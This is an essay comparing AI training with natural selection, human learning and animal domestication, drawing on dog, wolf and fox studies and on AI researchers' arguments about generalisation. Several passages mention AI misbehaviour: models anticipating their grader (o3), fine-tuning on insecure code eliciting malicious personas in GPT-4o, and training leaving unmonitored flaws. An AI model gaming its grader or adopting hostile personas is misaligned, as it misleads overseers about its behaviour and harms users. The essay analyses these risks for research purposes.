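Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that natural selection is a poor match for training. He instead compares training to a lifetime of learning, and the developer's code, including the reward function, to the genome. He imagines a designer who gives people innate drives suited to Africa 100,000 years ago, checks that they behave as intended there, and leaves. The designer returns today and finds people playing video games, using hormonal contraception and taking drugs to suppress the hunger the designer gave them.

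This account already includes fresh training runs, so Pope's objection doesn't defeat it. Human drives stayed the same, but people with those drives learned in a new environment, much of it made by people. By analogy, an AI system that keeps learning and inventing could create its own distribution shift, and tests in the original environment wouldn't cover the options it discovers later.

Byrnes acknowledges that developers can test and supervise their systems, unlike a designer who leaves for 100,000 years. He also describes the optimists' best counterargument, that preferences may extend further than skills. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still firmly oppose making one.

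His comparison fits some systems better than others. A chatbot that answers one question with fixed parameters can do little to change its environment. An agent that works for weeks, keeps notes and builds its own tools can do more, so a short test before release is weaker evidence of how it will perform after release.

### A small genome and a large network

Selection and gradient descent may be more alike than they look. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. In the standard notation of quantitative genetics,

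Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

where z̄ is the list of average traits in a population, W̄ is average fitness, and G describes how much the traits vary, and vary together, for genetic reasons. Gradient descent changes the parameters by −η∇L. Both rules take a step in a direction that improves the current score, and neither looks ahead to environments that haven't occurred yet. But a trait with no heritable variation can't respond to selection, whereas gradient descent can adjust any parameter that affects the error.

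In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that a genome can hold much less information than an AI model's parameters. The human genome has 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 190 times as much. They argue that such a small genome favours simple, general solutions. For example, genes that make someone a genuine friend may take less information than genes that specify when to fake friendship, while gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns.

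If that is right, a large network should be more likely than evolution to fit its training data with many narrow habits. In regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the smaller transformer switched to the general rule after fewer tasks, which offers some support. But larger image models usually lose less accuracy when the data shifts, so extra capacity is not simply a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the language models of 2024 as collections of relatively shallow patterns, but they call this a "wild guess", and they found the models of August 2025 somewhat less shallow.

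The small genome also doesn't limit what an adult knows. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel suggests that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution found an algorithm that learns during a lifetime.

### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy contrasts AI systems with animals. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Developers instead train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, and Karpathy calls the results "ghosts". He also calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

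Patel objected that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. If a model had mostly absorbed knowledge, it would have little else to rely on for problems that knowledge didn't cover.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy explains the jaggedness, or unevenness, of language models' abilities by contrasting their training with animal evolution. An animal has to handle many tasks, including dealing with rivals and predators that adapt to it, and "failing at any task means death". Text imitation, task rewards and user approval shape language models instead, and a model can do well on these while failing badly at something else.

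Training on average reward can favour a specialist where natural selection would favour a generalist. Suppose there are ten tasks. A specialist succeeds 99 percent of the time at nine of them and never at the tenth, while a generalist succeeds 85 percent of the time at each of the ten. The specialist has the better average, 89 percent against 85. But if survival requires success at all ten, the specialist always dies and the generalist survives about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰).

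The argument fits reinforcement learning better than pretraining. The pretraining loss becomes very large when the model gives the right token almost no probability, but a model can avoid that penalty by spreading its probability over many tokens, without learning the task.

Survival also tests an animal only on the tasks its environment contains. The jewel beetles had survived and reproduced for a very long time, yet males still tried to mate with beer bottles. Animals may well be less jagged than language models on the tasks their ancestors faced, but Karpathy's argument doesn't imply that they are less jagged on other tasks.

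### Two students

Sutskever finds the comparison with human learning more revealing. He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but with even more practice, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

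In the example, the student who practiced more could do worse in a new field even if long practice doesn't narrow anyone's abilities. Suppose a student's score is talent plus 10 points for every tenfold increase in hours, so that 100 hours add 20 points and 10,000 hours add 40. If both students score 100, the one who practiced for 100 hours has a talent of 80 and the other has a talent of 60. With 100 hours each in a new field, they would score 100 and 80. The heavy practice only made the contest result a poor guide to how that student would do elsewhere.

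That part of the analogy applies to models regardless of which optimiser produced the score. The experiments on transfer gave mixed results on the separate question of whether the training also damages other skills.

Sutskever also considers whether evolution could explain why, in his view, models generalise much worse than people. He thinks it largely could for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but only after years of seeing and moving with a brain that evolved for both. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically, so he infers that people have a better way of learning.

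People can't have evolved abilities specifically for a subject as recent as mathematics, but evolution could still have helped indirectly. They may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language, planning and keeping track of objects. They also learn from textbooks and exercises that earlier generations adapted to human learners, which Pope compares to better training data.

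### How far human skill carries over

Human expertise also depends heavily on familiar material. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces.

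The experiment had only one player at each level. In *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually keep an advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one than on real positions. This fits the original explanation, because random boards can contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance. The chess network from Mészáros and colleagues was also far weaker on boards crowded with knights, although that test measured play, not memory.

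Far transfer occurs when practice in one domain improves performance in another that has little in common with it. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet combined studies of chess lessons and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another engaging activity, so excitement and extra attention could explain much of the gain. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), they reviewed training in chess, music and working memory, and found that better-designed studies showed smaller effects and the best showed practically none.

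One objection is that these programmes are short and narrow compared with ordinary education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points. Schooling covers many subjects over many years, so this gain may be a human counterpart to the benefits of varied training in AI systems. School could also raise scores by teaching some of the specific skills that IQ tests use.

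A more important objection is that far transfer is separate from Sutskever's claim that people learn efficiently. Chess lessons may not improve a pupil's algebra, but the pupil may still learn algebra from a few dozen examples. The research on far transfer therefore doesn't refute his claim, though it does undermine the assumption that human skill naturally spreads from one field to another.

On that narrower measure, models sometimes do better than people. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved a model's science score. But science is closer to mathematics than algebra is to chess, and the training may have made the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

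### What a fair comparison would need

The amounts of data that a language model and a child learn from are hard to compare. According to Patel, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A child who hears 150 words a minute for five hours a day hears about 250 million words in 15 years, or some 320 million tokens, so the model's training data was nearly 50,000 times as large. But this ratio leaves out everything the child saw, touched and tried, as well as whatever the child inherited.

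The genome's size doesn't show how much training data it could replace. As plain text, 750 megabytes would hold only about 190 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the model was trained on. But a short procedure can replace an enormous amount of data, as the rule for carrying replaces a vast table of sums. If the genome specifies a good way of learning, it could replace trillions of tokens.

The comparison also depends on which stage of human life is used. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining is an attempt to do what both evolution and childhood do for people, and that it has no real human counterpart. Comparing all of pretraining with a teenager's ten driving lessons counts the model's preparation but not the teenager's. A fairer test of learning from scratch would count the preparation of both, and a test of learning something new would start with a pretrained model and an educated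 adult.

For the second kind of test, the task should be about equally unfamiliar to people and to the AI system. Both should get the same examples, feedback and chance to take notes, and the researchers should record how performance improves with each example as well as the final score. They should then change the task in the same way for both, since the results on the kiwi problem were hard to interpret without human scores.

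The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to this than most tests, because neither people nor models receive instructions. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in these games, compared with that of human testers, is evidence against the claim that models always adapt to new tasks much worse than people do. The comparison is imperfect, since many people have played video games for years and OpenAI may have trained the model on similar ones. A short game also doesn't test learning that builds up over months in a job.

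## Comparisons with domestication and selective breeding

AI developers choose what a model trains on and what earns a reward, much as animal breeders decide where their animals live, what they eat and which of them reproduce. Nobody designed the conditions in which humans evolved. For this reason Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human preferences, considers breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection.

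Domestication may have given dogs uneven abilities. They are very good at living with people, but they may have become worse at solving problems alone because people have fed them and solved many of their problems for thousands of years. A model that excels at what its developers rewarded and fails elsewhere would then resemble a dog that follows a pointing finger but can't open a box. Researchers have compared dogs with wolves to test whether dogs have these strengths and weaknesses, and whether domestication caused them.

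### Dogs, wolves and a closed box

In 2015, Monique Udell of Oregon State University gave ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten human-raised wolves a plastic container with a sausage inside. To open it, an animal had to hold the container down and pull a rope attached to the lid. Yirka (2015) reports in *Wolves found to be better at problem-solving task than domesticated dogs* that eight wolves succeeded when alone, compared with one shelter dog and no pet dogs. With a person standing by, eight wolves and one pet dog succeeded. When the person encouraged the dogs, four shelter dogs and one pet dog succeeded.

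According to Science News Explores' *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test*, the dogs touched the container for at most 5 percent of the time with a silent person nearby, while the wolves spent about 90 percent of each two-minute trial on it. Some of the dogs could evidently open the container but hadn't tried hard enough, although practice may also have helped, since the encouragement came after the other trials.

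In *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (2003), Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues taught dogs and hand-raised wolves to get meat by opening a bin or pulling a rope out of a cage. Both species learned equally fast. The researchers then secretly fastened the lid or rope and watched for two minutes. With the bin, five of seven dogs and two of seven wolves looked at the person behind them. With the rope, seven of nine dogs and two of seven wolves did. Miklósi and colleagues suggested that an early step in domestication was selection for animals that seek eye contact with people.

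### Asking for help or giving up

A dog that looks at its owner may be asking for help or may have stopped trying. Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*. They tested 15 wolves and 14 dogs raised the same way at a research centre in Austria, along with 19 pet dogs from Vienna and 11 free-ranging dogs from Indian cities. Each animal overturned a container three times to get food. The researchers then screwed the container to a board and gave the animal three minutes with it.

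All the dogs and 11 of the wolves looked at a person. Of the four wolves that didn't, three had spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds on the container. Among the animals that did look, those that worked on the container for longer looked later and for less time. Once the researchers accounted for this, wolves and dogs no longer differed in how soon or how long they looked, though wolves were still less likely to look at all. The free-ranging dogs had little experience of people solving problems for them, yet they looked back much as the pet dogs did.

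Persistence and looking at people are linked partly because time is limited. An animal that works on a container for 170 seconds has only ten left for anything else. The study therefore can't establish whether dogs look at people because they have given up, or give up because they expect help.

In *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018) tested the animals with no people present. They left a ball or a pipe full of meat, which the animals could smell but not reach, in the home enclosures of 12 wolves and 17 dogs with similar upbringings. Every wolf in the analysis tried to get at the meat in both objects. Among the dogs, 14 of 17 tried with the ball and 10 of 15 with the pipe. The wolves also kept trying for longer. One dog worked on the pipe for nearly 23 minutes, but the researchers excluded that result as an outlier.

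Dogs seem less persistent than wolves even when there is no human to ask for help. Rao and colleagues think this is because the two species feed differently. Wolves succeed in only 10 to 49 percent of their hunts, so a wolf that gave up easily would starve, whereas dogs mostly scavenge. According to Rao's *Motivation and persistence in problem solving in dogs and wolves* (2018), about three quarters of the world's dogs are free-ranging.

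If this is right, the dogs' lower persistence came from living on human refuse, without breeders having to select for it. Deliberate breeding may have played no part in the earliest stage of domestication either. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* describes two competing accounts, one in which wolves adapted by themselves to scavenging around people and another in which hunter-gatherers took pups from dens and raised them as pets. The comparison with a developer who sets a reward fits modern breeds better than it fits the first dogs.

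A dog's behavior also depends on its upbringing. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested hunting dogs in rural parts of Germany, Mongolia, Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu, with at least 30 dogs and their owners in each place. When faced with a box they couldn't open, dogs in all five societies looked at people. But the German dogs, which have to pass hunting exams, kept trying for longer than the dogs in Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu. Bräuer and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether a dog that looks at a person wants help or has given up.

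These experiments are much better evidence for a difference in motivation than for a loss of ability. When an AI system fails a test, it can be similarly unclear whether it lacks the ability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed unable to play some simple games until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves.

### Reading human gestures

Evidence that domestication improved dogs' skills with people is stronger. Scientific American's *Wolves Raised by Humans Can't Understand People like Dogs Can* reports that Hannah Salomons and colleagues tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf pups between 5 and 18 weeks old. A researcher hid a treat in one of two bowls and pointed at that bowl. The dog puppies were twice as likely as the wolf pups to understand where to go, and in another test they were 30 times as likely to approach a stranger.

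The wolf pups had spent day and night with people since they were about 11 days old, while the dog puppies still lived with their mothers and saw people only occasionally. Experience should therefore have favoured the wolves, which makes an inherited difference more likely. However, the dogs were retrievers being trained as service dogs, and Angie Johnston, a dog researcher who was not involved, wondered whether generations of breeding for helpfulness had widened the gap. Salomons replied that earlier studies had found little difference between service dogs and pets.

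Part of the difference between dogs and wolves in following human pointing may come from attention. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Győri and colleagues, 2009) found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more against the person holding them. Wolves can also learn. Miklósi and colleagues trained four of them for months. All four went to a container that a person touched. At first, none could follow a finger pointing from half a metre away, but one eventually did so in 80 percent of trials.

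Persistence might explain the results with unsolvable tasks, as *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024) acknowledges, but it can't easily explain why dogs look at people more in other situations. The paper cites studies in which dogs looked at people more than wolves of the same age did, even when the wolves had grown up with far more human contact.

Another possibility is that domestication made dogs more willing to follow. In *Trainability, persuasion, or coercion*, Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2025) tested 18 hand-raised wolf pups and 37 hand-raised dog puppies, though not every animal took every test. The wolves and dogs came when called and sat on command equally quickly, and they did not differ significantly when brushed or muzzled. But when a person made them lie on their backs, the dogs stayed down as long under mild force as without it, while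 the wolves did not. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, wolves and dogs were about equally successful at pulling ropes together with a human partner, but the wolves took the lead more often and sometimes stole the rope.

Deliberate breeding seems to have added to these differences. *Cooperative but Dependent* (2024) found that how much a dog looks at people during a difficult task depends partly on the work its ancestors were bred for. It also reports that dogs seem to have lost much of the wolf's inclination to cooperate with its own kind, which may be the best candidate for a lost ability.

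### The farm foxes

Breeding can also change traits that the breeder never selected. The most famous evidence comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in the late 1950s. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, he bred the foxes that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage.

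Within about ten generations, some of the foxes craved human attention. Belyaev's team also reported floppy ears, upturned tails and white patches, and later shorter, wider faces. Darwin had noticed similar traits in many domestic animals, and biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev concluded that selection for tameness alone had produced them. One proposed mechanism is a genetic change in the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that contributes to many of the affected body parts. Such a change could alter behaviour, colour and skull shape together.

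Lord and colleagues point out that the experiment began with farmed foxes, not wild ones. The foxes descended from animals on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had farmed foxes since the 1880s and selected them for appearance and behaviour. Photographs and records made on the island decades before the experiment show friendly foxes, white markings and occasional floppy ears. Researchers examined DNA passed down the maternal line in 24 of the experiment's foxes and found that all of it came from Canadian foxes.

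Some of the traits were also rarer than popular accounts suggest:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White markings | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears that stand up late | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the domestication syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is more likely to occur in the tamer animals within that population. They found no trait in the foxes that met all three conditions, mainly because nobody had published data on the last one. Researchers tested this last condition in rats selected for tameness and found that white spots and tameness were not inherited together.

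White markings were twelve times as common in the tame foxes, which the Canadian history alone doesn't explain. It accounts for where the markings came from but not for why they spread in one group. Chance is a possible explanation, because gene variants can become common by luck in a small population. If a variant starts with frequency p, the standard deviation of its frequency after t generations is

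√( p(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^t] )

where N is the effective number of breeding animals. With invented but plausible values of p = 0.05, N = 50 and t = 40, this is about 12 percentage points. A rise from 5 to 15 percent would not be surprising even if the variant had nothing to do with tameness.

Reduced fear may directly cause other changes, such as the longer breeding season seen in about 16 percent of the tame foxes. Stress suppresses reproduction in captive animals, and according to an early report from the experiment, foxes that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early.

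*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their conditions too restrictive because these exclude features nearly all domestic animals share. *The domestication of the larynx* (2024) defends the original conclusion and cites a similar experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selecting for tameness also changed physiology and brain chemistry. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) accepts that domestic animals share traits but proposes a different cause.

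Skull measurements support Lord and colleagues. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between wild and farmed foxes than between the tame and unselected farm foxes. Much of the change therefore probably came before Belyaev's selection, although the samples were small. Belyaev's experiment is good evidence that selection can make foxes tamer within a few generations, but weak evidence that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears.

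### Side effects in foxes and in models

If tameness did change other traits, the foxes would be a close parallel to a language model that becomes hostile after training on insecure code. The mathematics has the same form in both cases. In the equation for selection, Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄, a breeder who selects only for tameness changes the average of another trait by

Δ(other trait) = G_ot · β

where β is the strength of selection for tameness and G_ot measures how far the two traits vary together for genetic reasons. In a network, the dot product of two gradients plays a similar role, as it determines how a step that improves one behaviour affects another. In both cases the side effect is zero if the two traits or behaviours share nothing that the process can change.

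The evidence for side effects is stronger in models than in foxes, because researchers can satisfy all three of Lord's conditions. They can test the same model just before the training, so they know when a change appears. They can train a second copy on good advice or secure code and compare how often each copy misbehaves. They can also test for causation rather than association by strengthening or weakening an internal feature and seeing whether the misbehaviour changes, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Repeating the training, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, also shows how much of the result is due to chance.

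The claim that narrow training has side effects therefore doesn't depend on the fox experiment. If anything, the experiment is a reason not to assume that such effects always appear, or that two traits found together must have a common cause.

### Breeding for friendliness

Yudkowsky and Soares concluded from human evolution that training is unlikely to give an AI system the goals its developers want. Christiano replies that evolution was not directed at making people friendly or willing to accept correction, whereas selective breeding could be. He thinks humans bred for those traits would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the range of behaviour we see in people today. He finds it plausible that, with careful supervision by the smartest of the friendly humans, the process would keep working until far beyond current human abilities.

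People have bred dogs partly for how they behave towards people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone without provocation. Dogs don't try to leave as many descendants as possible, but their owners never wanted that, so it would be odd to call this a failure. Similarly, rewarding a model for helpful answers doesn't have to make it care about reward in itself. The model may just learn habits that worked in training, although the experiments on o3 suggest that some models do learn to anticipate the grader.

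Dogs are also a hand-picked example, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Lord and colleagues mention that Belyaev also tried river otters, but few bred in captivity and the experiment ended. Fur traders had failed repeatedly with foxes before the Canadian farms succeeded. Anyone who uses golden retrievers to estimate how well AI training will work should count such failures too.

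A dog's good behaviour also doesn't show what it would do with much greater abilities. A dog that loves company and play might use superhuman intelligence to arrange an endless supply of both, possibly without its human owners. Christiano assumes that breeders raise ability gradually and check the animals' friendliness along the way.

### The tiger's orange coat

Duncan Sabien of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving a personal view, objects that selection controls only the traits it acts on. A tiger's coat looks bright orange to humans, but deer and many of its other prey can't easily tell orange from green. The coat only had to fool the prey, so nothing penalised a colour that stands out to animals with better colour vision. Sabien expects AI training to leave similar gaps in traits developers don't measure, and he expects nobody to notice them until they matter.

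Sabien adds that dog breeders start with a familiar animal and change it in small steps, yet even they get unwanted results. Breeders who selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A neural network can vary in many more ways, and its developers understand much less about how it works.

In one of its earlier studies, Wirobski's group found that dogs spent more time than wolves with people who invited them to be petted, but also showed more signs of stress and had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who measured friendliness only by time spent with people would have missed the stress. A developer who rewards a model for answers that users like would similarly miss anything the users can't see.

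Sabien compared training to a set of tests that many different shapes could pass equally well. Zack Davis, a writer on AI alignment, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks Sabien's argument omits an essential point, that gradient descent doesn't choose among those shapes at random because networks are biased towards simple functions. Davis argues that anyone who expects the trained model to misbehave therefore has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be a bad one. He also thinks gradient descent gives more control than breeding, since nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English.

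The tiger example supports part of this reply. Mammals colour their fur with pigments that range from black and brown to reddish yellow, so tigers were unlikely to evolve green fur. Even where selection didn't favour one colour over another, the result depended on what the animal's biology could easily produce. Similarly, a network's behaviour outside its training data depends on its inductive bias.

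But a simple function isn't necessarily the one a developer wants, as CoinRun showed, so the training data matters a great deal. Sabien and Davis both say that developers don't know which data would produce the behaviour they want. Sabien thinks the preference for simple functions is real but too weak to rely on, and that developers should have to prove their methods safe. The two disagree mainly about how reassuring this preference is. That depends on how particular networks behave in particular new situations, so studying more animals won't settle the disagreement.

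### Choosing variants and following gradients

A breeder can only choose among the animals that are born, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter. The difference in efficiency can be enormous. Suppose we make 1,000 small random changes to a network with D parameters and keep the best one. Compared with a gradient step of the same length, it reduces the error by a fraction of about

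3.2 / √D

where 3.2 is roughly the largest value to expect among 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve. For a billion parameters, this is about one ten-thousandth. Real breeding does better than this, because animals differ in far fewer relevant ways and sexual reproduction combines useful variants from both parents. Still, it can't make millions of separate corrections in one generation.

This precision applies only to errors that the training signal measures, just as a breeder can't select for a difference that never shows.

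Reinforcement learning resembles breeding more than pretraining does, because it can reward only what already appears among the model's attempts. Belyaev's quick results similarly depended on existing variation, since some farm foxes were fairly tame before he started. Lord and colleagues cite a study that started with nervous dogs and changed behaviour within three generations. But after the model's attempts, reinforcement learning uses gradients to adjust all the parameters, and no breeder can adjust genes this way.

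### Skills a model never had

Domestication, when understood as a loss of skills, is a poor analogy for AI systems. If dogs are worse than wolves at opening boxes, they have presumably lost some of their ancestors' persistence. Bhatia's puzzle model failed on nearly solved boards, but no earlier version could solve them either. Most weaknesses that come from gaps in the training data, including the first language models' difficulty with rare ciphers, also involve skills the systems never had.

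Models sometimes lose skills. When Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated household, it lost some of its earlier skill at online shopping. This is closer to what people imagine happened to dogs, and it is much easier to study because the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the training and test both versions. Researchers can't compare dogs with their original ancestors, which were probably one or more wolf populations that are now extinct. Some of the differences between dogs and living wolves may therefore have arisen in the wolves.

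### Is post-training a kind of taming?

People often describe a pretrained model as a wild animal that post-training tames. In a blog post, the technology and innovation writer Wladawsky-Berger compares a raw language model to a powerful, unpredictable animal that is indifferent to human norms. He likens post-training to the domestication of wolves, since it makes the model "livable" without making it smarter in a narrow technical sense.

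One weakness of the comparison with domestication is that a pretrained model isn't wild in any useful sense. Wolves evolved for most of their history without people, whereas nearly everything a language model learns in pretraining comes from human writing. It can continue a polite letter as readily as a threat, and it has no stable temperament of its own. When Chu, Zhai and colleagues tried to start reinforcement learning directly from such a model, the problem was rambling rather than hostility.

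Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of post-training, can make a model much better at solving problems, even if most of the gain comes from using existing skills more reliably. The claim that post-training doesn't add ability is therefore out of date, though it may have been reasonable for early chatbots, whose post-training mainly taught them to follow instructions and respond pleasantly.

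Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's output, which is the clearest loss in the experiments on reasoning. This variety let Yue and colleagues' original models overtake the trained ones when both had many attempts. The trained models are a little like domestic animals that have lost some of their ancestors' range. However, Zhang and colleagues combined an original and a trained model and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy without losing variety, so the improvement does not require the loss.

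Training by imitation can do more damage, but Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model recovered as the same training continued. A similar recovery would be hard to find in the history of dogs.

Unwanted behaviour can also survive post-training. GPT-4o had already been post-trained when fine-tuning on insecure code brought out malicious characters, and in a similar experiment a little harmless training suppressed them again. This suggests that post-training mostly changes how readily a model plays each character, without removing its ability to play the unwanted ones.

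Biologists distinguish between taming, which changes how one animal behaves, and domestication, which changes what its offspring inherit. The hand-raised wolves in these experiments were tame, but their pups would not inherit that tameness. Post-training resembles domestication in that it changes the parameters, so every copy of the model inherits the result. But a short round of further training can reverse some effects of post-training, whereas a free-ranging dog remains domesticated even if it has never had an owner.
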